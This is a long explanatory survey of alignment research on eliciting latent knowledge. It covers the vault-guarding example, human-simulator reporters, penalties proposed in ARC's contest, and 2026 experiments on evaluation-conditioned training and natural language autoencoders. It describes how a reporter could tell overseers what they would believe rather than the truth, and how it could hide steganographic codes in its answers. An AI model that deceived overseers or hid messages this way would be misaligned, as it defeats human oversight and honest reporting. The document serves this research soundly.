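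A forum post, *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, objects that this is only a complaint about cost (IDA is a form of amplification), and that somebody guarding a diamond is hardly competing with anyone. The objection is fair for the diamond, since an owner in the example who was willing to pay six times as much would learn about the transistors. But ARC is concerned with developers who do compete, and whose rivals would not pay. Its argument depends on the ratio between the cost of explaining knowledge and the cost of finding it, which nobody has measured. If explaining costs only slightly more, the counterexample loses most of its force. Paying more would also leave the other doubts about debate and amplification, which Christiano and colleagues set aside only for the sake of argument.

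The Alignment Research Center uses "human simulator" to mean one that simulates the limit of a long process in which AI helps people train another AI system, which helps them train the next. The Center also concedes that such a simulator might be too slow or complicated for training to find, or might answer every question correctly. But it says someone would need a new argument to show this, and to show that the extra difficulty matters on the training data.

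### Teaching people the predictor's concepts

If gradient descent is much better than people at finding knowledge, people could use it to choose what to believe. This is the idea behind imitative generalization, a method from Paul Christiano that Beth Barnes explains in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

Her example is a set of labelled photographs of dogs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. The people involved don't know the breeds, and they need to label new photographs, including some of huskies on grass. An ordinary network might learn that a white lower half means "husky". Imitative generalization instead searches for a set of written instructions, z, that people find plausible and that would lead them to the known labels. It picks the z with the highest value of

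log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z),

where P(z) is how probable people consider the instructions, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability they would give to the correct label yᵢ for photograph xᵢ if they believed z.

Suppose people give "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" a probability of one in 1,000, and "a husky is any picture with a white lower half" one in 10 million. The two fit the labels equally well, so the sum is higher for the first by the logarithm of 10,000, or about 9.2. People then use the winning instructions to label the photographs with grass. People can't judge every possible z, so the developers train models to imitate their judgements. They keep collecting human answers as the search moves on, so the models never have to answer an unfamiliar kind of question.

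In the vault example, xᵢ would be the start of a video with the actions, and yᵢ the rest of the video. The search would look for the change in people's beliefs that most improves their forecasts. It might produce a note with facts about voltages and memory chips that assistants would have needed 5,000 units to discover by experiment. An operator who believed the note could carry out the transistor trick and label it correctly.

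Choosing a form for z is seriously difficult, because a text containing everything a vision model knows would be impossibly long. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the dogs from written instructions and having to go through each picture pixel by pixel. She suggests making z a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, so that the person could rely on parts marked "pointed ears" or "tail". But someone could mark the snow detector "husky" and fit the labelled photographs just as well. The hope is that people would judge such notes improbable once they saw that "husky" switched on without any contribution from the ears or tail.

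Christiano and colleagues again suppose that these difficulties can be overcome, and give ontology mismatch as their counterexample. The beliefs that best predict the video may not include the concepts of diamonds or robbers, or those words may mean something different within them. People who adopted these beliefs would predict every frame but be unable to say whether the diamond was there.

This may not be hopeless. Christiano and colleagues compare it to receiving the program that runs our universe, along with software that turns its output into video. Discovering the program might have taken tens of thousands of years, but people who could watch it run might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years. The right match might be obvious once they found it. They want to know how people would recognise the right match for any model. Until somebody can explain that, an owner looking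 for a translation may find a human simulator instead.

### H(1), H(2) and so on

Several contest entrants accepted that no evaluator would be good enough and proposed to extrapolate from a series of them, H(1), H(2) and so on. Each is more careful or better equipped than the last, and their judgements become correct if the series goes on long enough. In the vault example, H(1) might watch the video, H(2) might also read the scale, and each later evaluator might have ten times as much help from assistants. Developers can collect labels only from evaluators up to some H(N). They train the reporter on those labels and hope that it extrapolates to the truth, or at least to the judgements of a very late evaluator in the series.

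Suppose that N is 5 and that only H(9) and its successors would notice the transistor trick. A reporter that simulates H(7) can handle everything the first five evaluators got right, but it still answers that the diamond is safe. The Alignment Research Center points out that if simulating some H(M) beyond the training series is simpler and faster than translating directly, nothing in training favors the translator. The owner would see steady improvement in the tests and could not tell that the improvement had stopped at H(7).

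Developers can rule this out by attaching the number n to each label and keeping the early evaluators' mistakes. In the glare cases, H(1) says that the diamond is there and H(2), who has the scale, says that it is gone. A reporter that always answered as H(7) would disagree with H(1)'s labels, so to match all the labels, a reporter has to learn how the answers change with n. The owner then asks the reporter what H(1,000) would say.

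The Center expects that the simplest way to fit such data is to model how each label was produced, given the number attached to it. But nobody has ever produced a label marked 1,000, and nobody could. A reporter that models this correctly may treat a typing error as the most likely explanation, and answer as H(1) or H(5) would. Its training gives no basis for treating the number as a request for the truth instead, because both interpretations fit the training data.

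### Evaluation-Conditioned Training

In August 2026, Harris and colleagues published Evaluation-Conditioned Training, a method that resembles the version with numbered labels. Their tests on slanted text and one-digit sums were trials of this method. It adds a plain-language description of the evaluator to each training prompt, and the model learns to give the answers that each evaluator would reward. When the trained model is used, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator who never took part in training.

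For the test on political slant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers to 3,240 pairs of prompts on 60 topics from four points of view: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative and strongly conservative. A Llama model trained on these answers with a matching description of the evaluator in the prompt. It then answered 1,350 new pairs for an evaluator described as "unbiased". One comparison model got no descriptions, and another got them in random order to control for the extra text. In the test on sums, the evaluator's stated suggestibility ranged from 33% to 100% in training and was 0% in the final test. The table gives averages over five training runs for politics and nine for sums.

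| Measure | Before training | No description | Shuffled descriptions | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political pairs graded even-handed | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Political answers that refuse the request | 8.7% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Wrong sums accepted | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Users' sums judged correctly | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

The content of the descriptions clearly mattered. Shuffled descriptions had almost no effect, and on the sums the model accepted more wrong answers when the evaluator was described as more suggestible. In the political test, correct descriptions restored 15 of the 32 points of even-handedness that slanted training had removed.

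Harris and colleagues discuss what is in effect the Center's objection to H(n). A model might use the description only to identify which real evaluator was present, and so ignore a description that matches nobody. They argue that the model will also learn from what the description says, because even a small hint about the evaluator is useful in training. They say they remain uncertain and that the problem deserves more attention.

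Their results are some evidence against the most pessimistic version of the objection. In most runs, models given a description that never appeared in training did not answer at random or answer as they would for the most similar evaluator they had seen. But neither task required the model to go beyond what its evaluators could reward. In the sums, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it whenever the suggestibility score was below 1, which was true of about half the training prompts. The model had already earned rewards for honest answers and only had to extend that pattern to 0%. In the political task, "unbiased" lies between the progressive and conservative descriptions, and the model was fairly even-handed before training on slanted text.

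The experiment with sums also differs from the vault in how a model can be selected. During training, Harris and colleagues chose which saved version of the model to keep by testing it at a suggestibility score of 0.25, outside the training range. They could score that test because they knew the correct sums, but nobody could score a test on a photograph that fools every available evaluator.

The method therefore doesn't answer the objection to H(n), which is about mistakes that every evaluator used in training makes. It could still be useful. Harris and colleagues argue that describing how feedback is flawed is easier than giving flawless feedback, and that even a partial solution could improve the early AI systems that may help with safety research. A fairer test of the objection would use evaluators who all miss the same kind of fault, such as one class of bug in computer code, then tell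 the model that its evaluator misses nothing and check whether it reports that fault.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Other researchers have tested the baseline hope more directly, by training models on questions that people can check and testing them on harder ones. The related approach of unsupervised elicitation uses no human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model labels a set of examples itself, and an algorithm searches for labels that are consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On one of the paper's tasks, language models far outperform people, and prompting a model with labels from five human annotators failed to bring out its full ability. Weak human labels can therefore limit a model that would do better without them.

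In the same paper, researchers tested such a search on pairs of poems, counting a poem as better if it mentioned the sun. The search did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The search recovers concepts that are already prominent in the model, whether or not they are the ones users want.

This becomes a problem when another feature is more prominent than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both approaches on Llama models. For the easy-to-hard test, they trained on simple statements that one number is larger than another, then tested which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was judged correct. In some versions, a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution. In others, one solution had extra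 punctuation or a different tense. Performance fell with whichever of these features was most salient to the model. On statements by politicians, most methods picked up political leaning whether the prompt was about factual accuracy or political leaning.

They also tried conditions closer to the vault's, where nearly every plan is innocent. In one test, 99% or 100% of the training examples were harmless computer commands, and the methods then had to pick out malicious ones. Another test mixed mathematics with political value judgements, on which a good method should show low confidence. None of the methods was reliable across these tests. Combining labelled easy questions with unlabelled hard ones, or pooling several predictors, only partly helped.

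All these experiments measure accuracy, which is a poor guide to honesty. A reporter that simulates H(7) is much more accurate than one that simulates H(1), but no more honest. The test with the agreeable character comes closer to measuring honesty, because the character's opinion doesn't change the mathematics. If a method does well on the plain problems but badly once the character has given an opinion, it is reading something other than what the model can work out, since the model can still solve the problems.

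The opposite result would be harder to interpret, because a reporter that simulated a careful mathematician would also ignore the character. Developers could test for the difference between honesty and such a simulation by hiding evidence from the people who write the training labels and using it only in the test. But this works only for evidence the developers know about, which would not include the transistor effect.

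## Penalties on a reporter's size, speed and inputs

Developers could keep the labels they have, rather than seek better evaluators, and reward a reporter partly for how it arrives at its answers. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it covers only training that depends on behaviour. Christiano and colleagues look for a way to penalise something that the human simulator has to do and the direct translator doesn't.

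### Breaking the tie

The usual tool is a regularizer, a term in the training loss that makes some solutions more expensive than others. Training then tries to lower the score

error + weight × cost,

where the error measures disagreement with the labels and the cost might be the reporter's size or running time. Suppose both reporters have an average error of 0.2, because labellers made random typing slips that neither reporter can predict. The weight is 0.1, and the costs are invented.

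| World | Reporter | Error | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation is cheap | Direct translator | 0.2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Translation is cheap | Human simulator | 0.2 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Translation is expensive | Direct translator | 0.2 | 9 | 1.1 |
| Translation is expensive | Human simulator | 0.2 | 5 | 0.7 |

If the translator's penalty is small, training selects the translator, even with some bad labels. A simulator that halved its error by copying predictable mistakes would still score 0.6. If the translator's penalty is large, training selects the simulator at any positive weight on the penalty. In both cases, the developers would see a reporter that agrees with the labels.

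With a penalty weight of 0.02, the translator's lead in the world where translation is easy would be too small to make up for the copied mistakes. With a weight of 1, the translator would score 3.2, and a reporter that always answered "yes" could beat it with an error of 0.9 and no penalty.

### Description length

The human simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, a method for reasoning with it, and a way to extract the video from the predictor, while the translator needs only a dictionary that matches each human concept to a pattern in the predictor. A penalty on complexity might therefore favour the translator. Developers already penalise complexity in rough ways, for example by stopping training early or penalising large parameters.

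Suppose the human model has 1,000 concepts and each takes 100 bits to write down, so the simulator needs 100,000 bits. If a dictionary entry takes 50 bits, the translator needs only 50,000, and a penalty on size favors it. But an entry has no obvious maximum length. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that must report how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, the entry for "person" may be short. The entry gets longer if the predictor uses molecules, and longer still with atoms and then fields. At 300 bits per entry, the translator needs 300,000 bits, while the simulator still needs 100,000. The same problem arises in the Game of Life, where a dictionary entry has to list every cell of an object, while the rules for how objects behave grow more slowly than the number of cells.

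Developers could make the simulator more complex relative to the translator by training a reporter to answer a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator would then need only about one entry. The simulator would still need most of the human model, because what a viewer believes about the diamond depends on what they know about cameras and thieves. The penalty would favor the simulator only if the entry for "diamond" alone were about as long as the whole human model. If the single-question reporter were honest, developers could train a general reporter to agree with it.

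This is an improvement, but the simulator may not need to include its own model of a human. A good predictor of events in a vault needs to predict people, so it probably already contains a model of how they think. If a reporter could reuse that model with a 500-bit instruction, a 501-bit entry for "diamond" would be enough to make the translator longer than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues think such reuse is almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and reporter together. Their counterexamples don't rely on it, because even if reuse were prevented, a simulator built from scratch would still be shorter than the translator in some worlds.

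They also suggest that developers could shorten the dictionary by specifying that diamonds are rare, occur in the Earth's mantle, and are hard and sparkly, then searching for a function of the predictor's state that fits. The developers would not have to write out which arrangements of quarks are diamonds. A few facts might single out diamonds, and everything else people know about them would follow. But a function that detects what people would believe to be a diamond may fit these facts too. The specification therefore has to exclude the human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues don't know whether any short specification does.

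### Computing time

A penalty on running time has a better chance of favoring the translator. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the video, while the translator can look up something the predictor has already worked out.

Looking up the diamond's location may still be slow. If the predictor has 10 trillion nodes and the location depends on 1% of them, the translator has to read 100 billion nodes. A simulator that can reason as a person would in a billion steps is 100 times faster.

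However, the amount of computation human-style reasoning takes isn't fixed either. Suppose a video could result from any combination of 40 possible events, and the simulator can find the right combination only by trying all 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. The predictor has already found the right one, so the translator still takes 100 billion steps and is now 11 times faster than the simulator. Because the translator reuses the predictor's work, its advantage could last as predictors grow.

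This can affect training only if the training questions include the hard problems and the developers know the answers. Christiano and colleagues give encryption as an extreme example of a hard problem. If the camera shows an encrypted message, both a simulator and the predictor would take far too long to decipher it. The translator would then have no answer to look up, so the question would not separate the two reporters. If every training question is either easy for both or impossible for both, the simulator can still use less computation. The developers need puzzles that the predictor has solved and a simulator would have to solve again, and they need to be sure that the simulator has no shortcut, such as a rule of thumb that finds the right combination without trying them all.

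Christiano and colleagues say this counterexample leaves "much more hope" than their earlier ones, and *Musings on the Speed Prior* starts from that judgement. They cannot rule out that a clever set of questions would favour the translator. They would also be happy if the reporter with the lowest penalty translated directly only some of the time, because developers would then at least have a problem whose solution included direct translation.

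### Answers from before the end of the film

The predictor computes the forecast video last. A translator can stop once the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, but a human simulator seems to need the finished video. Developers could therefore let the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read, and penalize it for all the computation needed to produce them. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, it could read only the earliest inputs and repeat the predictor's work without penalty.

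Suppose the predictor works through events in 500 steps. In one case, a thief puts up a false screen and takes the diamond at step 300, and the screen rips at step 480. The translator can answer "gone" after 300 steps, but the simulator needs 480 steps to determine that the viewer will notice.

Christiano and colleagues counter with a more careful thief, who rigs the camera at step 100 so that it will always show a diamond, then takes the real one at step 300 only if nobody can detect it. At step 100, it is clear that the viewer will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet clear whether the theft will happen.

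| Case | Step at which the truth is clear | Step at which the viewer's belief is clear |
|---|---|---|
| The false screen later rips | 300 | 480 |
| The thief fixes the camera first | 300 | 100 |

A reporter can save time by looking for two kinds of argument at once, that the diamond will be there or that people will believe it is, and answering "yes" as soon as it finds one. Training may not penalize this shortcut. For example, a thief may tamper with the camera and then run away when an alarm goes off. The viewer's label, "yes", happens to be correct, and the shortcut reaches it 200 steps sooner than the translator would. If a later thief doesn't run away, the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

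Such a reporter still contains a translator because it needs one whenever the viewer's belief isn't settled early. If people knew which shortcuts the reporter used, they could remove them and keep the honest translator. Christiano and colleagues suggest finding the shortcuts by imitative generalization, which searches for knowledge in a form people can use. They estimate a less than 50% chance of improving the penalties enough to get such reporters.

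### A reporter that fits only one predictor

The direct translator is specific to one predictor, much as a dictionary is specific to one language. If developers changed how the predictor represents diamonds, the direct translator would start giving nonsensical answers, while the human simulator would keep working as long as it could find the forecast video. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

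The justification is that a translator contains information about the predictor, just as a dictionary contains information about the language it translates. In the earlier case, the translator needs 300,000 bits and the simulator 100,000. If the predictor's description is a million bits long, the translator might shorten it by nearly 300,000 bits, and so add almost nothing to the total length. But if a 10,000-bit program generates the whole predictor, the translator can save at most 10,000 bits and still adds at least 290,000.

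Christiano and colleagues add that a simulator can easily be made to fail with other predictors, as a dictionary does. It stores a copy of the short program, checks a few details of the predictor against it, and gives nonsense answers if they differ. It then works with exactly one predictor and gets the best possible score on this penalty. This works only if the predictor has a short description but performs a large computation, as when a few physical laws apply to every atom in the room.

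### The contest, and counting activations

Entrants to the Alignment Research Center's contest in early 2022 proposed further penalties. A strategy could win a prize if it worked on every counterexample already published, even if a new one would make it fail. The Center offered up to $50,000 for a single entry. Of the 197 proposals, 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Most entries explored approaches the Center had already considered, and they overlapped more than it had expected.

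Six of the prize-winners proposed limiting how much of the predictor a reporter can read. The human simulator needs the observations, while the translator might need only a few intermediate results. The developers could let the reporter choose which activations to read and penalize it for each one, or penalize it whenever another model could reconstruct the observations from those activations. Both versions fail in the careful thief example, because predicting what people will believe can take fewer activations than determining what is true.

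Alternatively, the developers could assign each question a fixed set of activations. This would work if the predictor's activations were laid out like a map, with the same group always describing the pedestal. But a predictor might keep a running list of facts in an internal language. Where it stores "the thief has the diamond" would then depend on which facts it had already recorded, so no fixed set would reliably contain the answer.

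Other entrants would show each of many reporters a random selection of activations. The owner already treats a plan as suspect if any reporter warns of tampering, so a few honest reporters would be enough. Suppose each activation has a 50% chance of being selected, translation needs three particular activations, and simulation needs 20. About one reporter in eight could then translate, and almost none of those could also simulate.

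Now suppose translation needs ten particular activations, while the forecast video can be recovered from any one of 20. Only one selection in 1,024 allows translation, and about one in a million leaves out all 20 copies of the video, so about one in a billion allows translation but not recovery of the video. The Alignment Research Center points out that less random selection patterns might help, but would still fail if people's beliefs are much easier to recover than the truth.

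Some entrants proposed hiding parts of the input, such as stretches of the video that may contain a clue. A simulator would then have to guess whether the viewer saw the clue. But it could still make its best guess, assuming the viewer was confident enough to give a label. Guessing takes extra work, but any predictor with incomplete input has the same difficulty.

### A screen that goes up faster and faster

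Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal that requires a reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose a thief blocks the camera with a screen that plays a film of the room with the diamond in it, then takes the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and half as long on each attempt as on the one before. By the tenth attempt it takes about 0.002 seconds, which fits between two frames of the video, so the video no longer shows the screen going up.

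The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, and the direct translator answers "gone" in both. The human simulator answers "gone" in the first nine attempts and "still there" in the tenth. Developers could penalise a reporter for giving very different answers when the predictor's activations are close together. They might limit the penalty to questions about things people expect to change gradually, such as the position of an object.

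The Alignment Research Center replies that similar activations can describe very different worlds. If the predictor stores its conclusions as sentences, "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault" differ by only one word, but the translator has to give opposite answers. If the thief makes the video look the same in both cases, the simulator gives the same answer both times, so the penalty favours the simulator.

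Training the predictor to use smoother representations may not solve this. A slight change in a ball's momentum can decide whether it clears an obstacle, and so greatly change where it is a few seconds later. A predictor that represents the momentum smoothly then represents the later position with a jump. The Center had not found any definition of continuity under which the translator was reliably smoother. The screen example suggests a useful test for a real vault, in which the owner could compare a plan with slower versions of itself. But tampering doesn't always have a slower version that people would notice.

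### Compressing what the reporter sees

Developers could also give the reporter only a summary of the predictor's state. They would train a compressor to keep enough information to answer a large set of questions, but too little for another model to reconstruct the video. A reporter that can't recover the video can't work out what a viewer would conclude from it. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer were among those who won prizes for this approach.

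However, the compressor can simulate the person itself, working out what they would believe after watching the video and passing on only those beliefs. The summary would match every label and leave out everything that has no meaning for people. It would be shorter than any summary that allowed honest translation, but would contain no information about the video beyond what the answers imply.

It is less clear that a compressor would have enough computing power to do this. The obvious method is to list every possible world, sort the worlds by the answers a person would give in each, and assign the shortest codes to the most probable combinations of answers. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million combinations, but 100 have more than 10^30. The Alignment Research Center says that approximations requiring less computation exist in some settings, which it counts as a further pessimistic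 assumption. In practice, it expects the best compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others. An owner who asks about one diamond would usually be much better off than with a pure simulator, but couldn't tell from the summary which kind of answer they had received.

### Growing up with the predictor

All of these penalties compare finished reporters. Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel won prizes for a plan that uses the history of training instead. Under this plan, developers train a series of increasingly strong predictors, each with its own reporter. They penalise the difference between each reporter and the one before it, not the total size of either.

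Suppose that a human simulator takes 100 units to specify. The first predictor is simple, and a translator for it takes 60, so the first reporter translates. Each new predictor is only slightly different, and adapting the translator adds 10 units, whereas switching to simulation would add 100. By the tenth predictor, the translator has grown to 150 units. A penalty on total size would now favor the simulator, but each update to the translator is still smaller than the switch would be.

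The Alignment Research Center links this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system honest early in training will stay honest because each update is small. Its counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a model that updates every cell might also start to keep a list of moving objects and average the two forecasts. The forecasts change gradually because the new method gets only 1% of the weight at first, but the old dictionary has no entries for that method.

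If a dictionary for the new method adds 150 units to the penalty and a simulator for it adds 100, adding the simulator is the update with the smallest increase. The reporter would then be honest only about what the predictor works out with the old method. As the predictor relies more on the new method, more of the reporter's answers become imitations, without any abrupt change for the owner to notice.

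The predictor might instead learn to convert between its two methods, simulating most of the grid as objects and expanding them into cells where the details matter. The reporter could use that conversion to extend its dictionary with little extra work. The Center replies that the predictor may gain more by using the same resources to improve the new method until it no longer needs the old one. That is possible, but it adds another pessimistic assumption to the ones about how hard translation is. The plan would be safest if developers could check for new prediction methods as they appeared, which would require tools for examining the predictor as well as the reporter.

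### The nine features

Before the contest, the Alignment Research Center listed nine features a world might have, drawn from its counterexamples. Entrants had to propose a strategy that would work in a world with all nine, or explain why some were impossible or could not occur together.

1. People and the predictor use such different concepts that a translation between them can be arbitrarily long to write down.
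2. The human model of the world is simpler than the predictor's, by an arbitrarily large margin.
3. The predictor's model is arbitrarily large and each human concept depends on a fixed share of it, so translation can take arbitrarily long to carry out.
4. A human simulator can easily reason well enough to match the translator on any question that a human questioner would think of.
5. A model can sometimes work out what people will believe before it works out what is true.
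6. The predictor's model is very large but has a short description, shorter than that of the human model.
7. Some plans involve tampering that the predictor foresees and that doesn't look suspicious to people.
8. After some tampering, no further action would reveal that anything is wrong.
9. Some undetectable tampering has nothing recognisable in common with detectable tampering, and nobody could use its early steps to tamper detectably.

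Features 7 to 9 prevent people from catching tampering by adding sensors, running later experiments or interrupting plans. The other six concern how the two reporters compare in size, speed and inputs. Several prize-winning penalties still work when all nine features hold, and fail only under a further assumption.

| What the penalty targets | Features that defeat it | Further assumption needed |
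|---|---|---|
| Description length | 1 and 2 | None |
| Computing time | 3 and 4 | None |
| Reading late variables | 5 | None |
| Working with many predictors | 6 | None |
| Number of activations, chosen by the reporter | 5 | None |
| Activations outside a fixed set | None | The predictor stores facts in unpredictable places |
| Activations outside a random set | 3 | People's beliefs can be recovered from far fewer activations than the truth |
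| Abrupt changes of answer | None | Similar activations can represent very different worlds |
| Information beyond a compressed summary | 4 | A summary of people's beliefs is cheap to compute |
| Changes from one reporter to the next | 1 and 2 | The predictor acquires a separate new method |

The Center's feature 4 rules out hard questions from the people who interrogate the reporter, but allows that someone designing the training might find a trick for generating them. The Center advised anyone proposing a regularizer to construct at least one concrete world with all nine features and check that the regularizer favors the translator there.

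### Would a real network have these features?

The physical examples probably exaggerate the danger. Christiano and colleagues believe that if a predictor modeled the world as atoms while people thought in solid objects, scientists would have an unusually good chance of catching up with it, and a suitable penalty could pick out the translation fairly easily. The physical world also has a limited number of layers, so the dictionary couldn't keep growing forever.

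Feature 4 also seems doubtful. Real scenes contain many problems that are hard to solve from the video alone, and solving all of them exactly would take an impossible amount of computation. A simulator would have to solve only the ones that matter for the labels. Whether it could do so depends on the questions, which the developers control.

Feature 6 also fits awkwardly with a world that contains people. Physical laws may be short, but a predictor also has to know the room's starting state, including what the people in it are like, and that takes a long description. Christiano and colleagues answer that both reporters account equally fully for how people answer questions, so this part of the description favors neither, and the rest of the predictor may still be short. They add that the question isn't completely settled.

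However, existing networks are already hard to interpret. If a single neuron represented whether the diamond was in the room, a penalty on size would make it easy to find, though researchers would still have to check that it didn't represent what viewers believe. The worry is that a familiar concept may correspond to a complicated function of many activations. Using a messy network wouldn't prevent this problem. Christiano and colleagues give a caricature in which a method works for tidy predictors with up to a billion parameters and messy ones with up to a trillion, because most of a messy network's parameters don't belong to one unified model. The method would still fail on larger messy networks, after earlier tests had looked reassuring.

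Feature 5 doesn't require exotic physics. Someone who knows that a thief controls the camera can predict what its owner will believe without knowing whether the thief has acted. The predictor also has its own model of people, which a good predictor can hardly do without and which reduces the computation needed for simulation. Neither consideration depends on the more fanciful assumptions, and together they make the penalties on late variables and on size the least trustworthy when used alone.

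Neither the 2021 report nor the contest results measure how heavily a translator and a simulator would be penalised in a trained network, so the argument depends on which worlds seem plausible. Even a network with all these features need not produce a simulator, since ordinary training doesn't search every possible reporter for the one with the lowest penalty. For the same reason, a penalty that favours the translator helps only if training can find the translator. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* concedes, about a related kind of counterexample, that one pathological case may interest only theorists. Such a case would leave open how to measure failures in practice and how to design methods that fail gradually.

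Christiano and colleagues would spread these penalties across their varied set of reporters, including at least one penalty on reading late variables and another that combines size, speed and the number of predictors a reporter works with. They would also add questions that are as hard as possible for a simulator but easy for anyone who knows what happened. A penalty that accidentally favoured the simulator would then do little harm, because the owner acts on any warning from any reporter. This approach fails if developers reward a reporter for alarming answers, or for disagreeing with the others to add variety, because its warnings would no longer be evidence of tampering.

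## Testing a reporter with a second AI or by changing the predictor's state

Penalising large or slow reporters can favour the wrong one if translation is complex or slow. Developers could instead test how a reporter's answers relate to the predictor's state. The direct translator's answers contain information about that state, so they should change when it changes and help anyone trying to reconstruct it. Many entrants to the contest proposed tests of this kind, and the Alignment Research Center found a way for a dishonest reporter to pass each one.

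### Answers that vary

When a plan that works and a photograph plan lead to the same video, only the direct translator gives different answers about them. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers are hard for a second AI to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's state changes.

But a reporter can earn this reward without translating anything. In the owner's small Bayes net, there is a one in 400 chance that the diamond is gone even when the video shows it. The reporter can use the predictor's activations as a random seed, converting them by arbitrary arithmetic into a number from 1 to 400 and answering "gone" whenever the number is 1. Its answers then differ between cases with identical videos, but the differences have nothing to do with the diamond. The answers rarely contradict a label, because people label only the questions they can answer with confidence.

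The reward may even favour the random answers. Suppose a guard walks past the door nine times out of ten, but people can't tell from the video whether one did and think either equally likely. The random reporter is then equally likely to answer yes or no, which makes its answer as hard to predict as a yes-or-no answer can be.

### Answers that help a second AI

The largest group of prize-winners, 16 people or teams including Carl Shulman, Holden Karnofsky and Mary Phuong, proposed rewarding the reporter for answers that help a second AI with some task. Random answers vary, but the second AI would find them hard to use. In the most common version, the second AI has to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and the reporter gets a higher reward when the guess is closer. In other versions, the second AI has to forecast later observations, tamper with sensors, or defend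 them from tampering.

If the reporter answers that a thief has the diamond, the second AI can guess that the predictor represents an empty pedestal and a heavier pack. If the answer comes from a random seed, the second AI would have to work backwards through the arithmetic to find which states could have produced it. That may take far too much computation, so the test is most promising when the second AI has little computing power.

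The reporter could get around this with steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. For example, it could answer "the diamond is there" when a certain activation is positive and "there is the diamond" when it is negative. Both answers would mean the same thing to people, but the second AI could learn the code.

The reporter can also put a code in the answers themselves wherever people are unsure. Suppose it answers 40 yes-or-no questions that nobody can check. If it ignores the truth and uses each answer to give the sign of one activation, the answers can carry up to 40 bits, enough to distinguish about a trillion messages. Honest answers usually carry less. If each true answer is "yes" with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the honest answers carry

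40 × (0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1)) ≈ 40 × 0.47 ≈ 19 bits.

Honest answers could match the code only if every true answer were as uncertain as a coin toss. A bit about the diamond may be worth more to the second AI than the sign of one activation, since the diamond's location affects many activations at once. But the code can include the diamond's location too. On average, the reporter could compress all 40 true answers into about 19 bits and use the other 21 for other information. The second AI would then know where the diamond was, but the owner, who reads the same answers as plain English, would not.

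The Alignment Research Center considers such channels essentially always available, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals that they defeated.

### Making the code harder to use

Prize-winning entries tried to close these channels. Developers can allow only short answers from a fixed list, or remove differences in wording before passing the answers to the second AI. They can also require consistent answers, which prevents a reporter from reporting the diamond both in a thief's pack and on the pedestal.

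Requiring the answers to be consistent removes most of the code's capacity. If only 1,000 of the trillion combinations of answers form a coherent story, the choice of story can carry at most about 10 bits. The reporter also has to find the story that stands for its message, and the second AI has to recover the message from the story. Both steps may take a lot of computation that honest answers don't require.

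In the Center's harder counterexample, the reporter encodes its message in answers about details the observations leave open. An extreme case is a question about the dark side of the moon, since the reporter's other answers don't constrain what it says. Developers could avoid questions so obviously unrelated to the vault, but a possible theft raises plenty of relevant questions that the video can't settle. A thief might have come through the door or the air vent, alone or with a partner, and any of these versions would fit the video. The reporter can choose among them according to the predictor's activations, so each choice gives the second AI information about them. The video also leaves open whether any tampering happened, so the reporter may use that answer as part of the code.

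This may not be possible with a reasonable amount of computation. The Center calls it a substantive additional assumption that this is possible, and awarded prizes to proposals that failed only for this reason.

### Rewarding reconstruction in a language model

Researchers at Anthropic have since trained language models with a reward much like the one the entrants proposed. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one model describes activations in English and a second reconstructs them from the description alone. The researchers trained both models to reduce the reconstruction error. The reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, whereas always guessing the average would explain none.

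To look for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, and the loss did not grow during training, so the exact wording carried little of the information. However, some early runs had produced garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on ordinary summaries written by Claude and penalising large departures from that starting point. They expect enough further training would probably still lead to a code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also discusses how such training can prevent descriptions that the second model can exploit but a person can't understand.

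A readable description can still be false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in which training started from deliberately wrong summaries. The trained pair explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a pair that started from ordinary summaries, but a grading model judged 99.3% of its claims implausible because they did not fit the passage Qwen had been reading. Even with ordinary summaries, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training for reconstruction.

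One possible reason is that a few true details accounted for most of the result. The false summaries still usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and a pair trained only on the paragraph about that word explained 67% of the variance. Another possible reason is that the false claims followed a pattern that the second model could learn to decode. They would then carry information the way the choice of vent or door does in the stories about the thief. Paraphrasing or translating the description would not expose such a code, because the code is in the claims, not the wording.

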